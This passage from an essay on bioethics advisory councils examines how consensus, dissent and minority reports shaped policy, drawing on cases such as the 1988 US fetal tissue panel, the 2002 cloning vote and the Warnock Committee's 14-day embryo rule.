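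The clearest evidence that membership affects the text comes from the US President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, which worked from 1980 to 1983 and whose members served staggered terms. In its last year, appointees of President Ronald Reagan replaced eight of its eleven members while a report on access to health care was in progress. Some of the former members and staff who answered Gray's survey thought the new members had weakened the report. The Institute of Medicine reports that several commentators thought the report's liberal premises, which staff scholars had written, did not match its conclusion, which reflected the conservative views of certain commissioners.

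The new appointees were only one reason for the concessions. Benjamin recounts that the staff wanted to declare a right to health care, but most commissioners and the staff's executive director did not. They settled on a weaker "societal obligation" to provide access. The philosopher Baruch Brody later argued that the commission should have presented rival theories of justice and their consequences, and asked society to choose. That would have given readers a better account of the dispute, but no single recommendation.

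### Where agreement already existed

Other reports by the President's Commission had a large effect on American law. In *Defining Death* (1981), it proposed that the law treat people as dead when either their heart and breathing or their whole brain, including the brain stem, had irreversibly stopped working. Brian and Cook-Deegan write that every state adopted a statute modelled on the report. *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983) became a standard reference for judges. Gray searched a legal database in 1993 and found 52 citations of the commission's reports in court cases. Of these, 36 were to *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment*, including three in the Supreme Court.

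The commission sought near-unanimity in all its work, but its reports had very different effects. Twelve of the 14 former members and staff who answered Gray rated the report on life-sustaining treatment "very successful". Only one gave that rating to the report on compensation for injured research subjects, and only one to the report on access to health care. A general policy of seeking unanimity cannot explain that difference. The commission's successes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the claim by Abram, who chaired it, and Wolf that near-unanimity gives a council its influence.

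Public demand explains more of it. Twelve respondents said outside interest was a major help to the report on life-sustaining treatment, and no more than four said the same of any other report. These are small numbers, and only five of the 18 former members who received the questionnaire returned it. Gray had also worked as a consultant to the commission. Still, the court citations support the same conclusion as the ratings.

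Agreement on both subjects had been growing before the commission met. A Harvard committee proposed a brain-based criterion for death in 1968, and Kansas wrote one into law in 1970. In 1976 New Jersey's highest court allowed the father of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state, to have her ventilator removed. One of Gray's respondents praised the report on life-sustaining treatment for having "crystallized the most progressive mainstream thinking". Another complained that in *Defining Death* the commission was "determined to uphold the emerging consensus", whether or not that consensus had a theoretical basis.

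The commission therefore seems to have put into words an agreement that many doctors and lawyers had already reached. This still helped, because legislators had a text to copy, and respondents credited *Defining Death* with making state laws uniform sooner. But not everyone outside those professions agreed. Some Orthodox Jews hold that a person whose heart is still beating is alive, and New Jersey later passed a law requiring doctors to use only the older heart-and-breathing criterion to declare death in people with religious objections.

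The philosopher Miriam Solomon makes a similar argument about the National Institutes of Health's consensus conferences, where panels issued statements on disputed medical treatments. She thinks researchers had usually agreed before the conference and the panel's real work was to publicize their agreement. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* objects that she examined only two of more than 157 conferences in detail. It also points out that an American panel in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 reached different conclusions about breast cancer screening. If the panels were only announcing what researchers already believed, it is unclear why they differed, though Solomon notes that countries may have different resources and values.

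### How a joint text can mislead

A consensus report misleads its readers if they assume that everyone who accepted the text also believes it. The philosopher John Beatty examined how this can happen in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), a study of geneticists who advised the United States on radiation. The National Academy of Sciences published the geneticists' report in 1956, when the public was alarmed about nuclear weapons tests.

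The geneticists reported agreement on key matters, such as how much mutation a given dose would probably cause. According to Dellsén's *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, they left out how much they disagreed about how to calculate their results and how uncertain those results were, apparently on purpose, because they feared losing authority on the main questions. A reader would therefore have known the panel's answer but not how much confidence to place in it.

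Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes Beatty on two possible motives for such silence. One is paternalistic, because experts may think the public is better off hearing a single voice, as children supposedly are when their parents hide their disagreements. The other is the concern for reputation that Visser and Swank modelled. Beatty adds that experts with a good record can point to it, so those without one have more to gain from hiding their disputes. Many ethics councils are in that position, since they can seldom show that their past moral advice was correct.

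Leaving out a disputed item can also distort the answer. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea levels. They left the contribution out of their 2007 projections, which turned out to be well below later observations. The panel stated that its range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, but someone who looked only at the agreed figures would in effect have assumed that the disputed contribution was zero.

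Beatty later worked with Alfred Moore on how a joint text could be honest. They began with the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of "joint acceptance", in which members openly agree to let a statement stand as the group's position, whether or not they believe it. A university department can jointly accept candidate A for a post even though one professor preferred candidate B. But in Gilbert's version, the professor is then expected not to criticise the choice freely in public, and outsiders may never learn that there was another view.

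Beatty and Moore therefore add the condition that members let a position stand because of the quality of the deliberation that led to it. They call this "deliberative acceptance". The minority says that it received a fair hearing, and the group has no need to hide the minority's view. Beatty and Moore argue that an audience has more reason to trust a position if the group tested it against a serious alternative and even the losing side agreed to let it stand.

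This is a good answer to the charge that a joint text must be deceptive. A council that wrote "three of us would have chosen differently, but we accept this as the council's position" would not mislead anyone. But the answer does not defend the 1956 report, because its readers could not tell which parts the geneticists believed and which they had accepted without believing.

*Explicating different ways of consensus making* raises two further objections. First, some groups have several persistent minorities and no position that convinces even half of the members. Second, Beatty and Moore may expect too much of a minority, which has to concede both that the process was fair and that the majority's text may speak for it. On moral questions, the second concession can be the harder one. A member who thinks that embryo research kills people may agree that the chair was fair and still refuse to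 let a permissive rule stand in their name, in which case the text speaks only for the majority.

### How to tell a genuine consensus from a forced one

If a council has published disagreements on related questions, that is one useful sign that its members really agree on this one. Dellsén argues that such disagreements can make experts' agreement more credible, because groups that agree on poorly supported claims probably agree too easily in general. He limits the argument to factual questions, but a version of it applies to an ethics council, because whether its members really agree is a factual question even if the subject is moral.

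Suppose a reader is 70 per cent confident that a unanimous recommendation is genuine. Suppose also that councils with a genuine consensus publish disagreement on related points 80 per cent of the time, and councils with a forced one 40 per cent of the time. If the reader finds such disagreement, their confidence should rise to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.82, or 82 per cent.

If readers find no published disagreement from a body, their confidence that its members genuinely agree should fall to 44 per cent. The figure is invented, but finding published disagreement will raise confidence whenever bodies that reach genuine agreement publish disagreement more often than bodies that force it. The National Commission does well on this test because it printed dissents in some of its reports.

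A lack of dissent is harder to interpret. The National Institutes of Health allowed its panels to publish minority statements, but Dang notes they did so only three times in more than 160 reports. If Solomon is right, there was usually little left to dispute, though the panellists may also have been reluctant to stand out. To choose between these explanations, a reader would need to know who was on each panel and what they had written beforehand.

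The reader can also check whether the agreed wording is specific enough to settle anything. The biochemist Peter Mitchell once published a table to show growing support for his theory of how cells make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. According to *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, he left out some of the experts and listed others as half convinced of the theory when they were convinced that only half of it was right. The basic version of the theory also had so little content that some of its strong opponents endorsed it. Asking each member of an ethics council to apply its text to a few specific cases would show whether the text has the same problem. If their answers conflict, the members still disagree about policy even though they endorsed the same text.

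Earlier drafts may show what members removed to get everyone's signature, as with the "red lines" that the EU expert group deleted from its AI guidelines. But members may also delete a passage because they were persuaded it was wrong, so a deletion does not prove that the consensus was forced. If they were persuaded, the council should be able to state the argument that changed their minds.

It also matters whether the council tried to find objections. Benjamin cites the physician Bernard Lo's advice that a chair should explicitly ask for doubts or appoint members to argue against the majority. A willingness to report failure to agree is another good sign, because it gives readers some reason to believe the council when it does announce a consensus. Benjamin describes a hospital committee that spent two years trying to decide whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse a life-saving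 blood transfusion. Its members changed their minds several times, then gave up on a common rule and described the competing principles instead.

Any of these checks may miss a dispute among people who do not sign the report. Staff of the President's Commission disagreed about how to define death in terms of the brain. In 1993, twelve years after the commission published *Defining Death*, one former staff member told Gray that the executive director had fixed ideas on the subject and that "staff dissent was largely suppressed".

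## Minority reports and divided votes: what later policy made of them

A council that publishes its disagreements gives a government more than one set of arguments to choose from. If Abram and Wolf were right that a council needs near-unanimity to have any effect, we would expect governments to ignore divided councils. Officials might also use a published dissent to justify rejecting the majority's advice. To test for either effect, we need to know what officials decided, what reasons they gave, and whether they had made up their minds before the council reported.

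### The fetal tissue panel of 1988

In 1987 researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, wanted to implant brain tissue from an aborted fetus in a patient with Parkinson's disease. The agency's director could legally approve the experiment himself, according to Childress's *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel*, but he expected controversy and referred it to Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health. In March 1988 Windom suspended federal funding for all transplants of tissue from induced abortions. He told NIH to convene outside experts and gave them ten questions, most about the connection with abortion.

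NIH appointed 21 people, including Childress. The chairman, Arlin Adams, was a retired Republican judge who opposed abortion, and the selectors also chose three members whom anti-abortion groups had backed. *Bioethical Catch-22* (Maroney, 1993) reports that supporters of the research worried about the three opponents, while the National Right to Life Committee later complained that NIH had packed the panel with people who favoured funding.

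Windom first asked whether it mattered morally that the tissue came from induced abortions. The panel answered that it did, but that using the tissue was "acceptable public policy" because abortion was legal and the research had important medical aims. Some members who supported this answer saw nothing wrong with abortion. Others thought it wrong, or at least undesirable, but believed that researchers could use the tissue without encouraging or endorsing abortion.

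The panel proposed safeguards to keep the decision to donate tissue separate from the decision to have an abortion. Clinic staff should not mention donation until a woman had decided to have an abortion, unless she asked. Nobody should pay her for the tissue, and she should not be able to choose who received it, so that no one would become pregnant to supply a sick relative.

Published accounts of the vote differ. Childress and Maroney report that 18 of the 21 members supported the opening answer and three opposed it, and Maroney cites the panel's report. Fletcher (1992), in *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics*, also gives 18 to 3. But Kinner (1999), in *Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue*, gives 19 to 2, citing a letter from the chairman, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993) gives 17 to 4.

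The panel voted on each of the ten answers separately, which may explain some of the confusion. The closest vote, on whether the woman's consent was sufficient, was 17 to 3 with one abstention. Four members signed dissents, so the figure of 17 to 4 may count signatures rather than votes. The best-supported figure for the opening answer, on the main question, is 18 to 3. If that figure is right, one of the four dissenters must have voted for that answer, and no single total can accurately describe the panel's disagreement.

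### What the dissenters wrote

The dissent's clearest effect was to make the majority give reasons for its answers. After two meetings, the panel had decided to submit short answers to Windom's questions with little justification. Then James Bopp and James Burtchaell, two of the opponents, brought in a long dissent. Other members feared that it would overwhelm their brief answers, so the panel met a third time and added reasons for each one. The final report included the vote on every question, three concurring statements, two dissenting statements and a dissenting letter.

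Bopp and Burtchaell argued that researchers who depended on abortion clinics for a regular supply of tissue would become complicit in the abortions, whatever their private views, and so would a government that paid for the research. Burtchaell compared the researchers to a banker who accepts drug traffickers' deposits because the trade will continue anyway. The majority replied that surgeons transplant organs from murder victims without approving of murder. Bopp and Burtchaell also argued that a woman who chose abortion lost any authority to donate the tissue.

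David Bleich, a rabbi, wrote in a separate dissent that the prospect of helping a patient would lead to some abortions that would not otherwise happen. He thought this harm was certain and immediate, while the medical benefits were distant and uncertain. The majority thought an increase in abortions was highly unlikely, since decades of research on fetal tissue had produced no evidence of one.

Part of this dispute was factual, but better evidence might not have ended it. In a concurring statement that ten other members joined at least in part, the law professor John Robertson argued that a small increase in abortions would not be a decisive objection, since society builds roads and bridges knowing that some people will die as a result. James Mason, who succeeded Windom as assistant secretary, later took the opposite view, writing that his department would refuse funding "if just one additional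 fetus were lost". A study that found a small effect would not have changed either man's position.

### Whether the dissent kept the moratorium in place

In November 1989 the new health secretary, Louis Sullivan, extended the moratorium indefinitely, though privately funded research could continue. He argued that the chance to help a patient would persuade some undecided women to have an abortion. He doubted that clinics could keep the decision to donate separate from the decision to abort, because staff might have to ask for the tissue before the abortion. He also expected successful transplants to increase demand for tissue.

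These arguments resemble the dissenters'. Fletcher identifies three formal objections from the opponents: that a woman who chooses abortion cannot validly consent to donation, that transplants create an incentive for abortion, and that researchers become complicit. He writes that Sullivan and Mason adopted the objections about incentive and complicity. Kinner also describes Sullivan as adopting the minority's position.

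But officials could have found the same arguments elsewhere. Before the panel existed, Windom had already asked in his list of questions whether the research would encourage women to have abortions. Just before the panel first met, the White House leaked a draft order that would have banned the transplants. The health secretary, Otis Bowen, said he would wait for the panel's advice unless the president ordered otherwise, and no order followed. So some people in the administration wanted a ban before any panel member had written a dissent.

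Sullivan also claimed support from the majority. In his letter to NIH, he noted that 18 of the 21 members had agreed that the source of the tissue was morally relevant. He left out the rest of their answer, in which the same 18 called the research acceptable public policy. Childress objects that Sullivan ignored the different things members meant by "moral relevance", and that the three who voted against the answer were opponents of the research. The panel had also made Sullivan's practical point about timing, writing in its report that tissue deteriorates too quickly for staff to wait until after the abortion to ask about donation.

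NIH's standing advisory committee reviewed the panel's report in December 1988, called it "a remarkable consensus" given how divided the country was, and voted unanimously to recommend lifting the moratorium. Sullivan rejected both this advice and the panel's. The panel's dissent may have made his decision easier to defend, but there is little reason to think he would have decided differently without it.

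The arguments he shared with the dissenters did not all influence policy equally. If using tissue from abortions made the government complicit in abortion, it should also have stopped funding other research that used such tissue. But according to Kinner, NIH spent about $12.4 million on human fetal tissue research in 1992, while the moratorium on transplants was in force.

Mason defended the distinction at a congressional hearing in 1990. He said that polio research had relied on lasting cell lines from three fetuses, whereas a single Parkinson's patient needed fresh tissue from two to four. He thought helping a patient directly would be a much stronger inducement to have an abortion than contributing to general research. Asked whether 30 years of fetal tissue research had increased abortions, he said he had no evidence of this, but considered transplants a new situation. Fletcher answers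 that much of the other research also used tissue from new abortions. Mason's defence therefore depended on predictions about incentives, for which he had no data, rather than on the claim that any use of the tissue was wrong.

### What the majority's concessions achieved

Members of the majority spent a lot of time adjusting their wording to win more support, but Childress recalls that the minority often voted against the result anyway. After Sullivan's decision, some panelists wished they had called the research "ethically acceptable" and not just "acceptable public policy". Mason claimed that moral considerations were not central for most of the panel, but Childress replies that the majority weighed them differently.

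Vague wording can be justified if it secures an agreement that members could not otherwise reach. In 1988, the opponents still voted no and published their own statements, so the majority ended up with a weaker text without winning their votes. A majority that expects a minority report anyway has good reason to state its own view plainly.

Congress passed a bill to end the moratorium, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it in June 1992. The House voted 271 to 156 to override the veto, 14 votes short of the required two-thirds. The bill would also have retroactively made the panel's report binding on the health secretary. Kinner writes that Bush vetoed two such attempts, but Maroney, whose account is more detailed, writes that a Senate filibuster stopped the second before it reached him.

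President Bill Clinton lifted the moratorium in January 1993, within days of taking office, and told NIH to write guidelines based on the panel's report. A law enacted that June adopted several of the panel's safeguards. It required a woman who donated tissue to state in writing that she had not chosen the recipient and did not know who it was. It also made it a crime to buy fetal tissue or to obtain it by promising that the donor could choose the recipient.

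The panel's advice therefore became policy after a change of president, more than four years after the panel reported. Gray observes that a report politicians reject may later succeed as the starting point for further discussion, as the 1988 report did. It was useful in 1993 partly because it contained detailed rules. Those rules also addressed one of the dissenters' main worries, that transplants would encourage abortion, though members of the majority had their own reasons for adopting them, such as protecting women from pressure.

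### Ten to seven on cloning for research

In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics published a divided vote instead of a majority text with dissents attached. In a divided vote, a council sets out two or more recommendations and says how many members support each.

All the members agreed that Congress should ban cloning to produce children, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. Ten wanted a four-year ban on the research, whoever funded it. Seven wanted to allow it under strict federal regulation. The eighteenth member had missed most of the meetings and took no position, according to CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban*. Members' personal statements appeared in an appendix, but the main report, including both recommendations, was the work of the whole council. PBS (2002) reported that the council preferred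 stating its differences publicly to forcing a "spurious consensus".

The ten votes also covered different positions. The President's Council on Bioethics described its majority as convinced that nobody should clone human embryos "at least for the time being". People who wanted a permanent ban could vote for that, as could people who only wanted more time for debate. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's temporary ban had been ambiguous in the same way in 1997. Readers of the 2002 report could at least read the personal statements to learn what individual members thought.

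Bush wanted a permanent ban on all human cloning, and the House of Representatives had passed one the year before. Even the ten members of the council's majority recommended only a four-year ban, so he would have lacked the council's support for a permanent ban even if it had published their view as its own and left out the other seven members. The dissent was therefore not really the problem for Bush, although PBS judged that the split appeared to undercut him.

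Congress enacted neither recommendation. The Senate had been evenly split before the council reported, so the council's division did not cause the deadlock. Congress also failed to enact the ban on cloning to produce children, which every council member had supported. The council's executive director described that recommendation as affirming an "existing, broad social consensus" in the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *To Clone or Not to Clone*. Agreement among the council members, and apparently among the public, was not enough to pass the ban in a Senate that could not agree on cloning for research.

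### The removal of Elizabeth Blackburn

On 27 February 2004 the White House dismissed two members of the council, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May. Both had spoken in favour of research on human embryo cells. Bush appointed three new members. Zimmer (2004), in *Bioethics of–and in–the Brain*, describes them as two political scientists and a surgeon whose earlier statements on abortion and stem cells matched the administration's views.

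A White House spokeswoman said that Blackburn's and May's terms had expired in January, but confirmed that every other member's had too, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in Corpus Callosum's *Strange Way To Run An Ethics Board* (2004). The expired terms allowed the White House to replace the two members but don't explain why it chose them.

Blackburn said she lost her place because she had disagreed with the chairman, Leon Kass, and had complained that the council's publications distorted the potential of embryonic stem cell research. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, summarised in BioEdge's *Sacked biologist fires another volley*, she warned that other scientists might refuse to advise the government if they expected it to manipulate their work for political ends.

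Kass denied the charge. He told Zorich (2004), in *A Bush Bioethics Brawl*, that the council was "diverse by design". In a newspaper article quoted in Reason's *Bioethics Blast from the Past*, he wrote that the views of the remaining members would show that Blackburn's opinions had nothing to do with her replacement. Some evidence supports him, since Janet Rowley, who shared Blackburn's criticisms and published them with her, was not dismissed. But both dismissed members supported the research, and their replacements seem to have leaned against it. The White House never gave a reason that would account for this pattern, so Blackburn's explanation is plausible but unproven.

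The 2002 vote divided the council mostly over what people owe to an embryo, but her published objections were largely factual. Blackburn and Rowley (2004) argued in *Reason as Our Guide* that two later council reports had presented the science incompletely and perpetuated myths. Other scientists could check these complaints.

Cook (2004), in *Ethics as Our Guide*, replied that the complaints were probably justified, since every committee report is a compromise. But Cook argued that they missed the ethical question, because even a perfect account of the medical benefits would not show that destroying embryos was acceptable. Cook is right that the science could not settle the moral dispute, but this does not excuse a misleading account of the science, because people on both sides need to know what the research might achieve. McLaren (2004), in *Scientists and Bioethics Councils*, made a similar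 point in the same exchange, quoting the council's own statement that fair ethical judgement depends on an accurate description of the facts.

A council should therefore handle objections about values and objections about facts differently. If a member disagrees about values, a personal statement may be all the council can offer. If a member says that a factual passage is wrong or one-sided, the council should check it and either correct the passage or explain why it stands. Printing the objection in an appendix would leave readers to settle a question the council was better placed to answer.

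The affair also exposed a weakness in the council. Bush had invited members to disagree in his 2001 order, but by early 2004 all of them were serving past the end of their terms, and the White House could replace any of them at any time. Such members may wonder whether they will be replaced if they object publicly, even if nobody intends a threat. Members of the 1974 National Commission were safer because they served for as long as the commission existed.

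### Stem cells in Germany and Austria

In Germany, a divided vote came before a parliament that was ready to decide. German law banned researchers from destroying embryos to obtain stem cells, but it did not ban importing cells obtained abroad. When German scientists asked for public money to work with imported cells, the government and parliament each consulted their own advisers.

German legislators received conflicting advice in late 2001 on whether to allow imports of human embryonic stem cells. On the government-appointed National Ethics Council, 15 members supported imports under conditions and ten supported a moratorium. On a parliamentary commission of legislators and outside experts, the majority opposed imports. Politicians on both sides could therefore cite an expert majority, but none could claim that the experts had settled the matter.

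In January 2002 the members of the Bundestag, Germany's lower house, debated whether to allow imports of human embryonic stem cells. They treated it as a matter of conscience, without party instructions, and chose limited imports over both a complete ban and a more permissive rule. The law passed that April bans imports except for important research that scientists cannot do any other way. The cells must come from embryos left over from fertility treatment and must have been extracted before 1 January 2002.

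The cut-off date addressed a worry much like Sullivan's in 1989, that research would create demand. Only cells produced before the date were allowed, so German orders could not lead anyone abroad to destroy another embryo. The date did not address the objection that it was wrong to benefit from the destruction at all. It also worked as a safeguard only while people expected it to stay fixed. In 2008 the Bundestag moved it to 1 May 2007 because researchers wanted access to newer cells. This gave producers abroad some reason to expect that Germany might later admit cells it still excluded.

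The law came closer to the position of the National Ethics Council's larger group than to the parliamentary commission's, but it also gave opponents a general prohibition and a limit on future demand. It is hard to say how much the experts' disagreement contributed to this compromise, because the legislators were divided themselves and might have reached a similar one after hearing from a single, unanimous council.

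Austria's bioethics commission split eleven to eight in 2002, when the government had to take a position on European Union funding for embryonic stem cell research. The decision lay with ministers, who combined parts of each group's position and presented the result as if the commission had agreed on it, even though the commission had honestly recorded its disagreement.

### Whether expert dissent makes a decision more legitimate

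Bogner and Menz (2010) compared the German and Austrian cases in *How Politics Deals with Expert Dissent*. They argue that disagreement among ethics experts can support the legitimacy of a political decision. Disagreement among ethicists about embryos suggests that expertise cannot settle the question, whereas a minister who sides with the wrong engineers about whether a bridge is safe has made a mistake that better advice could have prevented. When ethicists disagree, politicians can therefore say that the choice is properly theirs, and they have to defend it with their own reasons.

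The German debate fits this account well. Legislators took the experts' division as a sign that each legislator had to decide according to conscience. A unanimous council would have made this harder, because anyone who voted against its advice would have had to explain why they knew better.

Bogner and Menz drew their evidence from parliamentary debates and press releases, which show how politicians justified a decision but not whether citizens accepted it. A legislator may say that dissent among experts calls for a free vote, while a voter concludes from the same dissent that the experts were useless. The study leaves open whether dissent increases legitimacy in the sociological sense.

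The thesis is easier to defend as a normative claim. If citizens have a right to have their representatives settle such questions, a council that publishes its disagreement makes it clearer who is responsible for the decision. A forced consensus can obscure this, because politicians can present a contested moral choice as expert advice they merely followed. But this defence depends on a legislature actually deciding the question.

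Outside Germany, experts' dissent often did not lead to a decision for which elected representatives as a whole took responsibility. Sullivan extended the American moratorium by letter, without a vote in Congress. According to Fletcher, officials called it "indefinite" rather than "permanent" partly because a permanent ban would have required a formal procedure with public comment and would have been easier to challenge in court. When majorities in both houses of Congress voted to end the moratorium, the president's veto blocked the bill. After the cloning report of 2002, Congress debated but passed no law.

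Ministers also behaved differently from the German legislators. Sullivan claimed support from the panel's majority when he could have said openly that the panel was split and that he agreed with the minority. Austria's ministers likewise claimed an agreement that their commission had not reached. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that officials who decide without a parliamentary vote may still want to appear to have expert support. If so, a council can make misrepresentation harder by stating in one sentence what its majority recommends and which position the minority rejects. Sullivan's selective quotation would have been less convincing if the panel had put its conclusion before its concession about abortion.

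France provides a more recent example of a divided opinion followed by a parliamentary vote. In September 2022 its National Consultative Ethics Committee concluded that assisted dying could be ethically acceptable under strict conditions. Eight members added a reservation because they were concerned about changing the law while many patients still had no access to good palliative care.

President Emmanuel Macron then called a citizens' convention, and about three-quarters of its members favoured some form of assisted dying. In May 2025 the National Assembly approved an assisted dying bill at first reading by 305 votes to 199. On the same day it passed a separate bill on palliative care with no votes against, and both bills went to the Senate.

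Splitting the subject into two bills suited the eight members' concern, because legislators could support better palliative care whatever they thought of assisted dying. But the prime minister, François Bayrou, had asked for the split and had his own doubts about assisted dying, so the eight members' reservation may have had little to do with it. The ethics committee's majority had also called for better palliative care. Members of the Assembly had heard from the citizens' convention too before they voted, which makes it difficult to isolate the influence of either the committee's majority or the eight.

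## Compromises on procedure: time limits, licences and review dates

A council whose members cannot agree on a moral principle may still agree on who should decide, within what limits and for how long. This procedural compromise gives officials a rule to apply while the members continue to disagree. The best-documented example is the British rule that scientists may not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A committee proposed it in 1984, Parliament enacted it in 1990, and it is still in force, although many scientists now want to change it.

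### How the Warnock Committee reached 14 days

In July 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government asked a committee of sixteen to recommend policies on fertility treatment and embryo research. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin (2019) reconstructed the committee's discussions from interviews and from government files that became available in 2016.

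The committee agreed early on not to ask when life begins, and asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo and how far the law should protect it. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, explained that everyone accepts that an embryo is alive, but so are an egg and a sperm, and being alive doesn't determine how people should treat any of them. She thought asking whether an embryo is a person was no more helpful, because calling something a person already means that the law or morality should treat it in a certain way.

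The members spent their whole meeting on 9 November 1983 discussing embryo research. They started with a tally of the letters they had received: 284 opposed experiments on embryos, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and eight supported IVF. In a paper for the meeting, the committee's secretariat listed possible cut-off points at five or six days after fertilisation, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb; at eleven or twelve days, when it finishes implanting; and at 14 days. The secretariat warned that supporters of research tended to pick a limit according to how long scientists could keep an embryo alive, and that a technical breakthrough could overturn any limit chosen that way.

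One of the members, the biologist Anne McLaren, offered a reason based on the embryo's development rather than on laboratory technique. At about 14 or 15 days, a line called the primitive streak appears on the disc of cells from which the fetus will grow. Until then the embryo can split into twins, so it is arguably not yet a definite individual. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, quotes McLaren as saying that if she had to name the stage at which "I began being me", she would choose this one.

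The documents Franklin quotes show a more gradual decision than her own account, which dates the choice of the primitive streak to the November meeting. At that meeting the members agreed on which stages of development mattered, but two days later the committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, wrote that they had not yet decided on a cut-off. They settled on 14 days at their next meeting, on 8 December. According to the minutes, some members proposed that figure because they believed scientists already widely regarded it as reasonable.

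This limit was a compromise for Warnock too. Croft recorded in October 1983 that Warnock had privately said she had no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, but recognised that public feeling required controls and probably a cut-off.

The committee combined the limit with a licensing system. A new authority, with lay members as well as scientists and doctors, would license each research project. Researchers would have to show that their work was scientifically valid and required human embryos. Inspectors would check that they kept to their licences. Anyone who kept an unfrozen embryo alive for more than 14 days would breach the licence and commit a criminal offence.

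### The three dissents

The committee printed three expressions of dissent with its report. An encyclopedia-style summary held by Arizona State University, *The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, lists who signed them:

- Wendy Greengross and David Davies thought the new authority should license surrogacy, which the majority wanted to discourage.
- Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker opposed all experiments on human embryos.
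- Scott Baker, Anthony Dyson, N. Edwards and Greengross accepted research on embryos left over from IVF, but opposed creating embryos for research.

Eight of the sixteen members therefore signed at least one dissent. If everyone who did not sign agreed with the majority, the committee supported some research within the 14-day limit by 13 to 3, and creating embryos for that research by 9 to 7. Franklin's figure of seven dissenters on embryo research is correct, but four of those seven accepted the limit.

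Politicians described the committee's divisions in different ways. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 31 October 1984 vol 456 cc524-31* (1984), the opposition spokesman Lord Ennals praised the members for agreeing unanimously on 63 recommendations. Franklin counts 64 in total, and the dissenters rejected more than one, so Ennals must have overstated the agreement. The minister, Lord Glenarthur, acknowledged that members had divided over research and surrogacy, and gave this as the reason for consulting the public before deciding.

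Warnock conceded that ministers had probably hoped for a unanimous answer. She thought the committee was right not to give them one, because an undivided committee would have been unrepresentative and might have looked biased. Parliament still adopted the majority's main proposals in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 despite the dissents, which counts against Abram and Wolf's claim about near-unanimity. But the Act took six years, during which Warnock and McLaren lobbied almost constantly, and a unanimous report might have needed less lobbying.

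### Why the limit could work

When the committee reported, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for close to 14 days. Greely (2022) notes in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* that the practical maximum was about seven days for most of the next three decades. The limit therefore let researchers do everything they could then do and left room for progress. Opponents who could not get a ban at least got a limit that inspectors and criminal courts could enforce.

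Both sides could check the limit by counting days. In a 2008 interview that Franklin quotes, Warnock said the committee "desperately needed" a limit of this kind. She feared that a limit based on a stage of development would be open to dispute, because another scientist might claim that a different stage mattered more or that a particular embryo was developing late.

Under the 1990 Act, research on an embryo must stop after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, so slow development does not extend the limit. Time in frozen storage does not count, so researchers who culture an embryo for five days and freeze it for three years can culture it for up to nine more days after thawing it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics noted in 2017 that the law strictly contains a "primitive streak rule", though almost everyone refers to it by the number of days.

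McLaren's biological argument gave the committee a reason to draw the line near day 14. The political argument was that the public would not tolerate research without a definite limit. If scientists revise the biology, the first argument could weaken while the second still holds. Blackshaw and Rodger (2021), in *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule*, report that conjoined twins may, very rarely, arise as late as day 21. They also describe a rival theory that identical twins separate when the fertilised egg first divides. If the limit depended on when twinning stops being possible, the finding about conjoined twins might justify moving it to day 21, and the rival theory would justify moving it almost to fertilisation. But pressure to change the limit grew when scientists learned to keep embryos alive for longer, which has no bearing on when an embryo becomes an individual.

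The people who set the 14-day limit knew it was partly arbitrary. Warnock wrote in 1985 that the choice of 14 days was "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive". Croft told Franklin that there "isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special" and called the justification for 14 days tortuous. Franklin thinks future laws could avoid this "disingenuity" by relying openly on social agreement. Her suggestion has a practical advantage, because a limit that looks like a scientific finding can be undermined by later research. A committee could say that the public wants a limit, that most members can accept this one, and that inspectors can enforce it.

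Warnock also came to regret that the report used words such as "respect for the embryo". In a House of Lords debate in 2002, she said that researchers eventually pour the embryos down the sink, and nobody can do that respectfully. The phrase had allowed people who disagreed about what an embryo is to endorse the same text, much as "dignity" did for the nine people drafting guidance on tube feeding. It was less harmful here because the committee also wrote specific rules, so a researcher could apply for a licence and stop on day 14 without knowing what "respect" meant.

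### What happened when scientists reached the limit

The 1990 Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the licensing body that the committee had proposed. Other countries copied the time limit. Cavaliere counts more than a dozen that have written it into law, and Franklin names India and China among those that restrict research to the first 14 days. When Parliament revised the Act in 2008, a health minister, Dawn Primarolo, cited the limit on keeping embryos that contain both human and animal material as one of several "genuine safeguards", according to Right To Life UK's *HFEA propose removal of 14 day limit for experimenting on human embryos*. Right To Life UK campaigns against embryo research, but the quotation shows how a government could use the limit to reassure people about a new kind of experiment.

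In 2016, research groups in Britain and the United States reported that they had kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. Some scientists and ethicists soon called for a later limit, arguing that longer experiments were now possible and could help explain miscarriages and birth defects. Warnock disagreed, writing in a 2017 article cited by Blackshaw and Rodger that the limit should stay for the time being. She warned that extending it would vindicate those who had called the original rule the start of a slippery slope, especially since nobody had raised the issue until scientists could go further.

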